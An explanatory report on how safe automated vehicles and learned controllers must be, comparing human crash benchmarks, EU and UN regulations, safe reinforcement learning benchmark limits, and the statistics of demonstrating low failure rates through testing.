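The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, developed the idea of "learning assurance", machine learning's counterpart to development assurance, in its Concept Paper Issue 2. That guidance covered systems that assist people or work alongside them. EASA (2026), a third edition put out for comment until 12 August, adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human may supervise remotely or not be present.

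Binding rules are at an earlier stage. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported the agency's first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025. The proposal contains general specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA drew them up in response to the EU's AI Act and expects them to maintain the current level of safety. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that the agency was still moving towards such requirements in September 2026.

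## How safe must an automated vehicle be compared with a human driver?

Aviation regulators derived a fixed numerical target from the accident rate of their day. Road regulators have instead mostly required an automated vehicle to be at least as safe as a human driver, so they must decide how safe a human driver is. That estimate depends on the city, how many crashes are reported to the police, and whether the baseline includes drunk drivers.

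### How often people crash

US police recorded 5,930,496 crashes over about 3.2 trillion miles of driving in 2022, according to figures cited on Waymo's safety data site. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles. Deaths are much rarer, at a little over one per 100 million miles in recent years.

A fleet's crash rate should be compared with the 3.3 vehicles involved in crashes per million miles in 2022 (10,528,849 vehicles in total), not with the figure of 1.9, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts only its own miles, so a robotaxi that crashed after 100 miles would look twice as dangerous as those two drivers by the first measure, though it was just as safe. The rate quoted earlier for American drivers, one crash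 per 800,000 km, is close to the per-crash figure. The average vehicle is in a police-reported crash about every 490,000 km.

Waymo also publishes human crash rates for the places where its robotaxis have driven enough to allow a comparison. These rates come from state crash records and count crashed vehicles per million miles, excluding motorways.

| Area | Serious injury or death | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | Any injury |
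|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.10 | 1.32 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 0.15 | 1.23 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 0.17 | 2.32 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 0.22 | 2.77 | 6.44 |
| San Francisco | 0.39 | 1.93 | 6.71 |
| All five | 0.21 | 1.61 | 3.77 |

Human drivers in San Francisco have 3.4 times as many injury crashes per mile as those in Phoenix. Their injury-crash rate is also twice the national rate for all police-reported crashes, including those without injuries. A robotaxi that matched the national average while driving in San Francisco would be much safer than the average human driver there.

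The ranking of cities also changes with the type of crash. Austin has half San Francisco's injury rate but a higher rate of airbag deployments. One possible reason is that a car can badly hurt a pedestrian or cyclist without setting off an airbag.

### From police records to a benchmark

A human benchmark is a crash rate for human drivers on comparable roads. To build one, Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where the robotaxis operate. They keep only the data for passenger vehicles on the types of road the robotaxis use.

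Next they correct the human crash rate for unreported crashes. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so the researchers multiply the human rate by 100/68, or about 1.47. Without this correction, the Phoenix figure would be about 1.33 instead of 1.95.

The correction for unreported crashes is a national estimate, and reporting probably differs between cities. If San Francisco's police learned of 80% of injury crashes, the city's benchmark would be about 5.7 instead of 6.71. Waymo doesn't correct its benchmarks for crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries. Some of those crashes probably go unreported too, so these benchmarks probably make human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

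The last step adjusts for where in the city the fleet drives. Imagine a city whose human drivers have eight injury crashes per million miles in the centre and two in the suburbs. If they do 20% of their driving in the centre, the city's average is 3.2. A robotaxi fleet that does 70% of its driving in the centre needs a different benchmark:

0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2 crashes per million miles

A fleet with four crashes per million miles would look worse than the city's drivers before this adjustment and much better after it.

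The same weighting applies between cities. Weighting each area's injury rate by Waymo's mileage there gives the overall figure of 3.77, whereas a plain average of the five areas would be 4.17. If Waymo doubled its driving in San Francisco and kept its mileage elsewhere the same, the overall benchmark would rise to about 4.5, even if human drivers' injury rates stayed the same in every area.

The researchers can't adjust for higher crash rates late at night because the mileage data are annual averages. The benchmark also includes hardly any driving in snow. The company being evaluated built the benchmark itself, but it publishes the data and has described the methods in peer-reviewed journals, so outsiders can check the result.

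### Which human driver?

All of these rates describe the average driver, which is the right comparison for finding out whether robotaxis have made a city's roads safer. But the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. If a share f of all miles is driven by impaired drivers, who crash k times as often as sober ones, then

average rate = sober rate × (1 − f + fk)

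If impaired driving is ten times as risky as sober driving, the average rate is 18% above the sober rate when 2% of miles are driven impaired, and 45% above it when 5% are. These inputs are invented, and the real ones are hard to find because nobody records how many miles people drive drunk.

In some of its research, Waymo uses a stricter comparison, an imaginary driver who is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict" (NIEON). Researchers can put this driver and the robotaxi into the same simulated emergency and see which of them avoids the crash. They can't easily turn the result into a crash rate per mile, because real drivers are not always sober and attentive, and nobody knows how many miles they drive when they are.

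Another option is to compare robotaxis only with human drivers of recent cars. Waymo describes a study of insurance claims that found 92% fewer injury claims for its robotaxis than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for human drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The robotaxis' claim rate was therefore 8% of the rate for all drivers and 10% of the rate for drivers of the newer cars, so drivers of the newer cars had about 20% fewer injury claims than drivers overall. That figure is rough because the percentages are rounded, but the choice of comparison group clearly matters.

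British law sets a higher standard than the average driver. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent" human drivers. The phrase resembles the test for careless driving, which is whether someone fell below the standard of a competent and careful driver. Courts are used to applying that test to a single manoeuvre, but it is much harder to turn into a crash rate, since even careful and competent drivers crash occasionally and no official statistics cover them separately.

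The Act also aims for safer roads overall. This is close to what German regulators and engineers call a positive risk balance, which requires automated driving to cause less harm in total than human driving would. Germany's federal ethics commission on automated driving adopted this test in 2017.

An automated fleet can have fewer injury crashes overall than human drivers and still be more dangerous for some road users. At the benchmark rates, human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over the 271 million miles that Waymo's robotaxis had driven by June 2026. About 200 of those would have involved pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. An automated fleet that doubled those 200 crashes and halved the other 820 would have 810 in all, so the balance would be positive even though those road users were in much more danger.

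### Europe's one in ten million hours

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets EU rules for fully automated vehicles, defines an "unreasonable risk" as an overall risk, to occupants and other road users together, that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The comparison applies within the automated vehicle's operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions it is designed for. An automated vehicle that is only as safe as a manually driven one therefore satisfies this definition.

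Manufacturers then have to set their own acceptance criteria. Where data exist, they must take account of accident statistics, the performance of "competently and carefully driven" vehicles, and the state of the art. A footnote suggests a number. Based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars, it offers 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion for bringing a system to market. At 30 mph, this converts to

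10⁻⁷ ÷ 30 = 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per mile, or 0.33 per 100 million miles

That is less than a third of the recent US death rate. The criterion is set per hour, so its per-mile equivalent falls as speed rises, from 0.5 per 100 million miles at 20 mph to 0.17 at 60 mph.

A limit of one death per ten million vehicle hours looks stricter than the current average in Europe. The EU had 19,500 road deaths in 2025, so Europeans would have had to drive 195 billion hours to meet that limit, or about 70 minutes a day for every inhabitant, including children. Some of those deaths involved only motorcycles or bicycles, but excluding them is unlikely to bring the average down to the limit.

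The number is 100 times looser than aviation's 10⁻⁹, but it covers deaths from all causes, while aviation's applies to a single failure condition. Some in the industry want a much stricter target. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and automated driving systems, has proposed 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour.

Crashes between two vehicles also distort the comparison again when deaths are counted per hour. When two human drivers collide and one person dies, the statistics divide one death by the hours of both cars. When a robotaxi collides with a human driver and one person dies, the statistics divide that death by the robotaxi's hours alone. A small robotaxi fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would therefore appear more dangerous than human drivers.

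The footnote is not binding, and manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leads to no unreasonable risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026 but did not change the footnote. Most fully automated vehicles still come under a small-series scheme, which allows up to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type each year. If 1,500 such vehicles each ran for 3,000 hours a year at exactly 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, they would cause about one death every two years.

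The binding numbers in the 2022 rules concern particular situations. When another vehicle cuts in, for example, the automated vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision is longer than a set threshold. This time is the gap between the vehicles divided by their closing speed v. The published thresholds match the formula

threshold = v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here β is the vehicle's maximum braking, ρ is the time it takes to start braking and τ is the time it takes to reach full braking. For a car closing at 60 km/h, with β = 6 m/s², ρ = 0.1 s and τ = 0.3 s, the threshold is 1.64 seconds. It is 3.63 seconds for a bus with standing passengers, because braking as hard as the car would throw them over.

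A reaction time of a tenth of a second is much faster than any human driver's. Elsewhere, the same rules set the reaction time of other traffic at 1.5 seconds. If the formula used that delay, the car would need about three seconds to avoid the crash. The EU therefore requires far better than human performance in this situation, although its general standard requires only parity with human drivers.

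The 2026 amendment is stricter for automated valet parking, where cars may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with anyone or anything in their path.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two parallel texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, adopted under separate international agreements. They don't cover systems that only assist a driver.

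Under the new global rules, an automated driving system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. The manufacturer must also show that the system poses no unreasonable risk by presenting a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Manufacturers also need an audited process for managing safety and must keep monitoring and reporting how their vehicles perform on the road.

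Neither report of the adoption gives a maximum crash rate. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, concludes that the draft a UN working party approved in January has no objective, quantitative performance requirements. For example, the draft states that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" but sets no permitted frequency. The technical details do include numbers. One amendment proposed in May, listed in *ADS* (2026) on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, would set a deceleration of 4 m/s² for one kind of fallback and a recording window of seven seconds before and after an event.

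The omission was deliberate. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Manufacturers are therefore left to interpret "competent and careful". In May the UK proposed guidance under which each manufacturer would explain how it determines and applies the concept, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). A manufacturer could compare its system with a modelled reference driver or define good driving behaviour. A revised draft on GlobalAutoRegs adds that no single approach is presumed better.

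Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same rule with quite different levels of safety. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, raised this problem in comments on the draft. It accepts the hypothetical human driver as a general concept but considers it insufficient without objective criteria for measuring whether a vehicle is equivalent to that driver. It also wants independent experts to assess safety cases, because otherwise the manufacturer alone would decide whether its vehicle was safe enough.

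The term "unreasonable risk" also means different things in different places, so it doesn't settle how safe an automated vehicle must be. In the EU it means more risk than manual driving. In the US it is part of the legal definition of vehicle safety, and Consumer Reports notes that NHTSA mostly decides what counts as unreasonable when it investigates defects and breaches of its standards. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and Sidley says the US will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations.

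The rules may become more specific. GlobalAutoRegs reports that at least two rounds of amendments are planned, with final drafts due by January 2029. The international motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but wrote in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that they should not be taken as "the definitive validation of this technology".

### Is matching humans enough?

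The main argument for accepting a small improvement over human drivers is that waiting for a larger one would lead to more deaths. Suppose human drivers would cause 1,000 deaths a year on roads where an automated fleet could replace them. A fleet that is 10% safer would prevent 100 deaths a year, so delaying it for ten years to perfect it would result in 1,000 preventable deaths. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study that modelled the choice in more detail and found that deploying earlier could prevent more harm, even if the first systems were only marginally safer than people.

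This argument is strong if early deployment doesn't slow later progress. But a few shocking crashes could lead the public to reject automated cars altogether, in which case releasing a barely better system might cause more deaths than a short delay.

The benefits would also be unevenly shared. In the earlier example, where 2% of miles are driven impaired, a sober driver who switches to a robotaxi of average human safety takes on 18% more risk, while a drunk driver who switches cuts theirs by 88%. The city as a whole may gain, but the sober passenger has good reason to want a robotaxi safer than the average human driver. Pedestrians don't get to choose, but the EU rules give them some protection by forbidding manufacturers to value the lives of people outside the vehicle less than those of people inside, a condition that a simple risk balance lacks.

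Requiring a robotaxi only to match local drivers would also let it injure people 3.4 times as often in San Francisco as in Phoenix. That makes sense if the aim is to avoid making either city worse, since San Francisco's streets are harder to drive. But part of the difference may come from bad human driving, and it is hard to see why that should allow a robotaxi to injure more people.

In a Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 US adults in December 2024, 68% thought safety standards should be stricter for automated vehicles than for ordinary cars, and only 3% thought they should be less strict. The result doesn't show how much stricter the standards should be, and people might answer differently if told that a stricter standard would delay a technology that saves lives. Still, it suggests that many people would not accept an automated vehicle that was merely as dangerous as the drivers it replaced.

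Matching human drivers also gets harder as their cars get safer. Waymo estimates that automatic emergency braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which make up roughly a quarter of all crashes. If every human-driven car had it, the human crash rate would fall by about an eighth, and an automated vehicle that had only just matched human drivers would then crash more often than they do.

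## What failure rates does reinforcement learning research accept?

Regulators start from accident records, but reinforcement learning researchers usually take their safety limits from a benchmark, a standard set of simulated tasks for comparing algorithms. The most common limit is 25 "cost units" per episode of 1,000 steps. Experimenters picked that number by hand, without estimating how much harm is tolerable.

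### The limit of 25

The number comes from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in November 2019. OpenAI's announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), describes it as a tool for measuring progress towards agents that respect safety constraints while they train. A robot crosses a cluttered floor to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. It should avoid pillars, fragile vases, moving objects and "hazards", circles on the floor with no physical substance. Each step in which the robot does something unsafe adds one unit of cost.

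Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind the release, allowed an average of 25 cost units per episode. Each unit is one time step of simulated contact or trespass, so a robot at the limit spends 2.5% of its time in violation, or 90 seconds of every hour. These violations are far less serious than catastrophes. A robot can reach the limit by staying in one hazard circle for 25 steps, without touching anything.

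The software has no built-in limit because Ray and colleagues considered that a choice for the user. Most later work still used 25, including the benchmark's successor, *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Even this limit is hard to meet. PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method that raises the penalty for unsafe steps whenever the limit is exceeded, went over it on 6 of Safety-Gymnasium's 20 navigation tasks.

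Because the limit applies to an average, a policy could comply even if it violated the constraint throughout one episode in 40, provided the other 39 had no violations. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) found that five standard algorithms exceeded the budget in the worst tenth of episodes on three navigation tasks.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable in safety-critical applications, so they set the limit to zero and count the episodes without a violation. Their method avoided violations in 99% of episodes on an easy task, driving a car in a circle, but in only 66% when the car had to reach goals among hazards. A rival method avoided them in 89% of episodes on the harder task, but its score on the task itself was negative. Zero may be a sensible limit to train towards, but it isn't a substitute for a target rate.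 Regulators name an acceptable rate, partly because no finite test can demonstrate a rate of zero.

### What recent papers report

Researchers normally train the same method several times from different random starting points, called seeds, and run each resulting policy for some number of test episodes. If n independent episodes pass without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A small test therefore cannot demonstrate a very low failure rate, however well the policies perform.

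*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) defines a catastrophe as an episode with a cost above 100 units, or four times the usual limit. Tetteh and Fleming added feedback from an image-recognition model to PPO-Lagrangian. In simulated driving, the catastrophe rate fell from 31.6% to 19.4% in dense traffic but rose from 14.0% to 32.7% in the easiest setting. Some of the improvement in dense traffic may have come from cars that hardly drove, since 28.6% of the new method's episodes had zero cost but very little reward, compared with 5.2% without the added feedback.

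At the other end, the method that Yun, Li and Azizan propose in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had no failures in 10,000 episodes of a 20-second lane-keeping task. Across the eight methods they tested, the share of episodes that stayed safe ranged from 1.8% to 100%. Their method also has a proof of safety, which assumes that the equations of motion are known. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) likewise reports a final collision rate of 0.0% on an obstacle-avoidance task, but with only 20 test goals for each policy.

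Some driving papers accept quite frequent crashes. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) calls its collision rate "very low" based on two collisions in 400 simulated runs. (It prints the rate as 0.05, but two in 400 is 0.005.) Even 400 runs with no collisions could only have shown that the rate was below about 0.7%. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets a safety threshold of 0.05 for driving through intersections. If each collision adds one unit of cost, that threshold allows roughly one crash in every 20 crossings. The paper tested each algorithm on 500 episodes after training with five seeds, which could at best show a collision rate below about 0.6%.

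Real robots are slower to test, and their "failures" are usually unfinished tasks. In *RL-100*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) report 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials across eight tasks, including pouring, folding towels and juicing oranges, but most combinations of task and policy had only 50 trials. When they changed the objects or surfaces without retraining, success averaged 90%. In *SEVI* (2026), a robot trained to plug in a USB connector succeeded 83% of the time. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) reports an average success rate of 50%, up from 38.3%, on three tasks with 20 tests each. Even 20 successes in 20 tests would be compatible with a 14% failure rate.

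The table gives the lowest failure rate that each evaluation could have supported with no failures at all.

| Study | Task | Policies × test episodes | Failures reported | Floor, all policies together | Floor, one policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wagner and colleagues | Simulated car among hazards | 5 × 50 | 34% | 1.2% | 5.8% |
| Tetteh and Fleming | Simulated driving, dense traffic | 10 × 50 | 19.4% | 0.6% | 5.8% |
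| Yun and colleagues | Simulated lane keeping | 10 × 1,000 | None | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* | Obstacle avoidance | 30 × 20 | None | 0.5% | 14% |
| *SEVI* | Real robot, USB connector | 3 × 50 | 17% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Lei and colleagues | Real robot, towel folding | 1 × 250 | None | 1.2% | 1.2% |

Wagner and colleagues used the last 50 episodes of training instead of a separate test. The last column matters most to anyone deploying a controller. Results pooled across seeds describe the training method, but a manufacturer would install a single policy, and one out of ten could be much worse than the rest.

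Small evaluations can also mislead about which method is safer. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) compared PPO-Lagrangian with a version that used image feedback, on a task where a simulated car must reach a goal. It reported catastrophe rates of 8% and 5%, based on nine and six catastrophes in 120 episodes each, and called the improvement small but consistent. When Tetteh and Fleming ran 1,200 episodes per method on the same task a few months later, the rates were 13.2% and 12.7%.

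More seeds also reduce the uncertainty. *CRAX* (2026), a faster simulated benchmark, trained each method with 20 seeds to measure how quickly it shrinks. The 95% confidence interval on the final score was about 40% of the mean with three seeds, the number Ray and colleagues used, and 22% with five.

*RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 episodes per task for drawing conclusions about single tasks, and *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) recommends about 100 real trials for reporting one success rate. That is enough to estimate a success rate to within ten percentage points, but it is very little evidence of safety, because 100 trials without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 3%. Even that claim is optimistic if the trials aren't independent, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an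 operator.

### One hourly scale

The next table converts these results and the industry targets to events per hour. The events differ enormously in severity, so the differences between the rates don't measure differences in danger.

| Event | Rate per hour | Conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym cost units, at the limit | 900 | 25 per 1,000 steps, assuming ten steps a second |
| Episodes with any violation, simulated car among hazards | 12 | 34% of 1,000-step episodes, assuming ten steps a second |
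| Episodes costing over 100 units, dense traffic | 7 | 19.4% of episodes, assuming 100 seconds each |
| Unsafe events while a real robot learns to plug in USB | 5 | 15 per three-hour session |
| Collisions, simulated drivers trained by self-play | 1.8 | 0.44% of nine-second scenes |
| Collisions, simulated motorway merging | 0.9 | 2 in 400, assuming 20 seconds each |
| Failures of a juice-making robot in a shopping mall | Below 0.43 | None in seven hours, 95% confidence |
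| Lane departures, simulated lane keeping | Below 0.054 | None in 10,000 episodes of 20 seconds, 95% confidence |
| Police-reported crashes, US human drivers | 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 vehicles per million miles at 30 mph |
| Road deaths, US | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | About one per 100 million miles at 30 mph |
| Deaths, EU indicative criterion for automated vehicles | 10⁻⁷ | None needed |
| "Critical" failure of one rail function | 10⁻⁷ | None needed |
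| Catastrophic failure of one rail function | 10⁻⁹ | None needed |
| One catastrophic failure condition in an airliner | 10⁻⁹ | Average over flight hours |

Few robot-learning papers report any hourly rate. *Habilis-β* (2026) is an exception. Its robots repeat a task continuously, typically for an hour, while the researchers count how often a person has to intervene. This is much closer to how a factory would judge a robot, but one hour without an intervention is only enough evidence to claim a rate below about three per hour.

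### Why the numbers are so far apart

Benchmarks exist to separate good algorithms from bad ones, which takes far fewer trials when failures are common. *Physical AI* calculates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy, with the usual statistical settings. With the same settings, telling a 10% failure rate from a 5% one takes about 430 episodes per policy, and telling one failure in 10,000 from one in 20,000 takes about 470,000.

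Designers therefore make the tasks dangerous on purpose. Safety Gym's harder levels contain more hazards, and Ray and colleagues included algorithms that ignore safety to show that the tasks were not trivially safe. In the lane-keeping task of Yun and colleagues, the route swings 2.5 metres to each side but the safe zone ends at 1.8 metres, so a car that follows the route exactly leaves the safe zone and fails.

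Failures in simulation also do no harm, and many algorithms need them to learn, whereas an airline can't improve its flight software by letting it fail repeatedly in flight. Ray and colleagues point out that standard methods that don't store past experience must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them.

Finally, most of these policies are never deployed. A researcher can publish a policy that crashes in 20% of episodes if the previous best crashed in 30%, and nobody has to decide whether 20% is tolerable. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that results from their benchmark may not transfer to complex real-world applications. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a doctoral thesis, treats reliability in use as a different problem from good performance in a controlled evaluation, and one that needs additional methods, such as detecting when a policy is about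 to fail.

### A benchmark violation is not a plane crash

A rate of 900 cost units an hour is nearly twelve orders of magnitude higher than 10⁻⁹ catastrophes an hour, but most of that gap is meaningless because rolling over an imaginary circle counts toward the first figure and hurts nobody. It would be unfair to say that researchers who use the limit of 25 accept a catastrophe every few seconds.

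The gap is smaller in a like-for-like comparison. At an assumed 40 km/h, the self-play drivers collided roughly 1,100 times as often per kilometre as human drivers crash in San Francisco. Learned control can do better, since the policy trained in the Gigaflow simulator drove more than 75,000 hours between incidents at the same assumed speed.

Allowing for severity doesn't close the gap for the weaker systems. Even if only one simulated collision in 10,000 would have killed someone, the self-play drivers, at 1.8 collisions an hour, would cause 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ deaths an hour, which is 1,800 times the EU's indicative criterion. That assumption is generous, since US roads have about one death for every 190 police-reported crashes.

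Even when a policy never fails in testing, the evidence can be too weak. The 10,000 clean lane-keeping episodes add up to about 56 hours of driving. If one lane departure in 10,000 were fatal, they would support an upper bound of about 5 × 10⁻⁶ deaths an hour, which is still about 50 times too high. This bound holds only if the simulated car's dynamics match the real car's. The proof by Yun and colleagues could justify a much lower bound than their test does, but it also depends on that match.

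## How many failure-free trials does it take to show a given rate?

The 3/n bound used above for robot tests comes from a short calculation. As before, a controller that fails with probability p on each independent trial has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of getting through n trials without a failure. A tester who wants to catch controllers that miss the target sets p to the target rate and picks n large enough that such a controller would rarely get through:

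(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(1/α) ÷ −ln(1 − p) ≈ ln(1/α)/p

At 95% confidence, ln(1/α) is ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so the test needs about 3/p trials. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Target rate | Failure-free exposure, 95% confidence | Failure-free exposure, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% per trial | 299 trials | 459 trials |
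| 10⁻³ per trial | 2,995 trials | 4,603 trials |
| 10⁻⁴ per trial | 29,956 trials | 46,050 trials |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million hours (3,400 years) | 46 million hours (5,300 years) |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours (342,000 years) | 4.6 billion hours (525,000 years) |

The years assume one machine running day and night. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving 3,000 hours a year, would cover 3 billion hours in ten years, but the public would be riding in them all that time. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% makes the test about 50% longer, while a target rate ten times lower makes it ten times as long.

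### Tests with a few failures

One failure ends a failure-free demonstration, but the record is still worth something. With k failures in n trials, the exact upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have had a probability of only α:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α, summing from i = 0 to k

When failures are rare, the Poisson distribution gives nearly the same answer with less work. Writing m for np, the expected number of failures, the condition becomes

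e⁻ᵐ (1 + m + m²/2! + … + mᵏ/k!) = α

The solution for m replaces the 3 in the rule of three, and is 4.74 if one failure is allowed and 6.30 if two are. For a 1% target, the exact binomial formula gives 299 trials with no failures allowed, 473 with one, and 628 with two.

At 95% confidence, a controller that is safer than the target requires is more likely to pass a longer test. The table shows how often it would pass.

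| Failures allowed | Length of test, in multiples of 1/p* | Passes if twice as safe as required | Passes if ten times as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.74 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6.30 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 7.75 | 46% | 99% |
| 10 | 16.96 | 77% | Over 99.9% |

A controller that is twice as safe as it needs to be will therefore fail the shortest test almost four times out of five. Even a controller that is ten times as safe as it needs to be will fail about a quarter of the time.

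The tester has to choose the number of allowed failures in advance. Suppose a developer plans a failure-free test of length 3.00, has one failure, and then asks to extend the test to 4.74 under the one-failure rule. A controller exactly at the target rate can now pass in two ways, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. That chance would rise further if the developer could keep extending the test after each new failure.

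### Why testing falls short of life-critical rates

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a target for aircraft software of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. Software that just met this target would run for an average of ten billion hours between failures. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to occur.

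A single failure is poor evidence of whether software is good or bad. Butler and Finelli wanted a test that would reject good software at most 5% of the time and pass software that fails ten times as often only about 1% of the time. That test ends at the third failure. With 10,000 copies running, good software would take an average of 342 years to reach it.

They then found that a popular shortcut, the "reliability growth model", would also require impractically long testing. The model extrapolates the fall in a program's failure rate as programmers find and fix bugs. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. On the fitted curve, each fix divided the failure rate by about four. At ten inputs a second, meeting the target requires a failure rate of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, which the curve reaches after 23 fixes. But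 the 23rd bug would cause a failure only once in about 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding that bug alone would take 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

The shortcut fails because a bug that causes failures at a rate just above the target takes about as long to appear as it would take to test the target directly. The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that the trend holds for another 17 fixes beyond the data, and real debugging has diminishing returns. Littlewood describes IBM data in which about a third of the faults in large systems would each show up only once in 5,000 years of running.

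People can extrapolate in the same way for learned controllers, since successive versions of a driving system usually need fewer human takeovers. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) accept that trend for planning but reject it as a basis for safety claims.

Testing works much better for systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly. By Butler and Finelli's figures, 1.3 years of testing could show that a system meets their target if it receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test. They thought this had little practical use, because slow systems usually take longer to process each input. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) is more optimistic about small programs. Ashmore's test setup ran 320 cases per second on each processor core. At that speed,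 a 32-core machine could run the 4.6 million tests needed to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per demand, at 99% confidence, in under eight minutes. In under four hours, it could also try all 134 million possible inputs to a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three on-off flags.

Nobody could list every possible input to a controller that sees through a camera, because even a 32-by-32 image in which each pixel is either black or white has about 10³⁰⁸ possible versions. Ashmore concedes that software running continuously would need millions of hours of testing to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour.

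According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4, the strictest level, but also notes that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. Demonstrating even the loosest SIL 4 rate, 10⁻⁸ per hour, takes 300 million failure-free hours at 95% confidence.

### What a clean record predicts

A passenger may care less about an upper bound than about whether the car will get through the next year without a catastrophe. Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini answered that kind of question in 1993 with a Bayesian argument, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate and updates those probabilities as evidence arrives. They found that a system that has run for t hours without failure has about an even chance of running another t hours without failure.

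The result follows if every failure rate λ starts out equally plausible. A system with rate λ survives t hours with probability e^(−λt), so after a clean run each rate has a weight proportional to e^(−λt). Averaging the chance of surviving a further s hours over those weights gives

P(no failure in the next s hours) = t/(t + s)

When s equals t, this probability is one half. A fleet of constant size needs 19 failure-free years to have a 95% chance of another. A fleet that has one failure-free year and then grows to five times its size has a one in six chance of a second.

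The answer depends on how much weight each possible rate is given before testing. Giving every rate equal weight reproduces the rule of three almost exactly. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice that is also meant to be neutral, gives more weight to very low rates. After t failure-free hours, it raises the chance of surviving another t hours from 50% to 71%. It also cuts the length of a failure-free demonstration at 95% confidence by about a third, from 3/p to 1.9/p. With little or no failure data, a prior chosen for mathematical convenience can therefore shorten the required testing by several years.

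### What prior evidence can add

Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have seen how carefully the developers worked, or proofs that parts of the software are correct. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) reports that Britain's nuclear regulator asks for such evidence alongside independent checks that include statistical testing. But hardly anyone could use this evidence to justify a specific probability for every possible failure rate.

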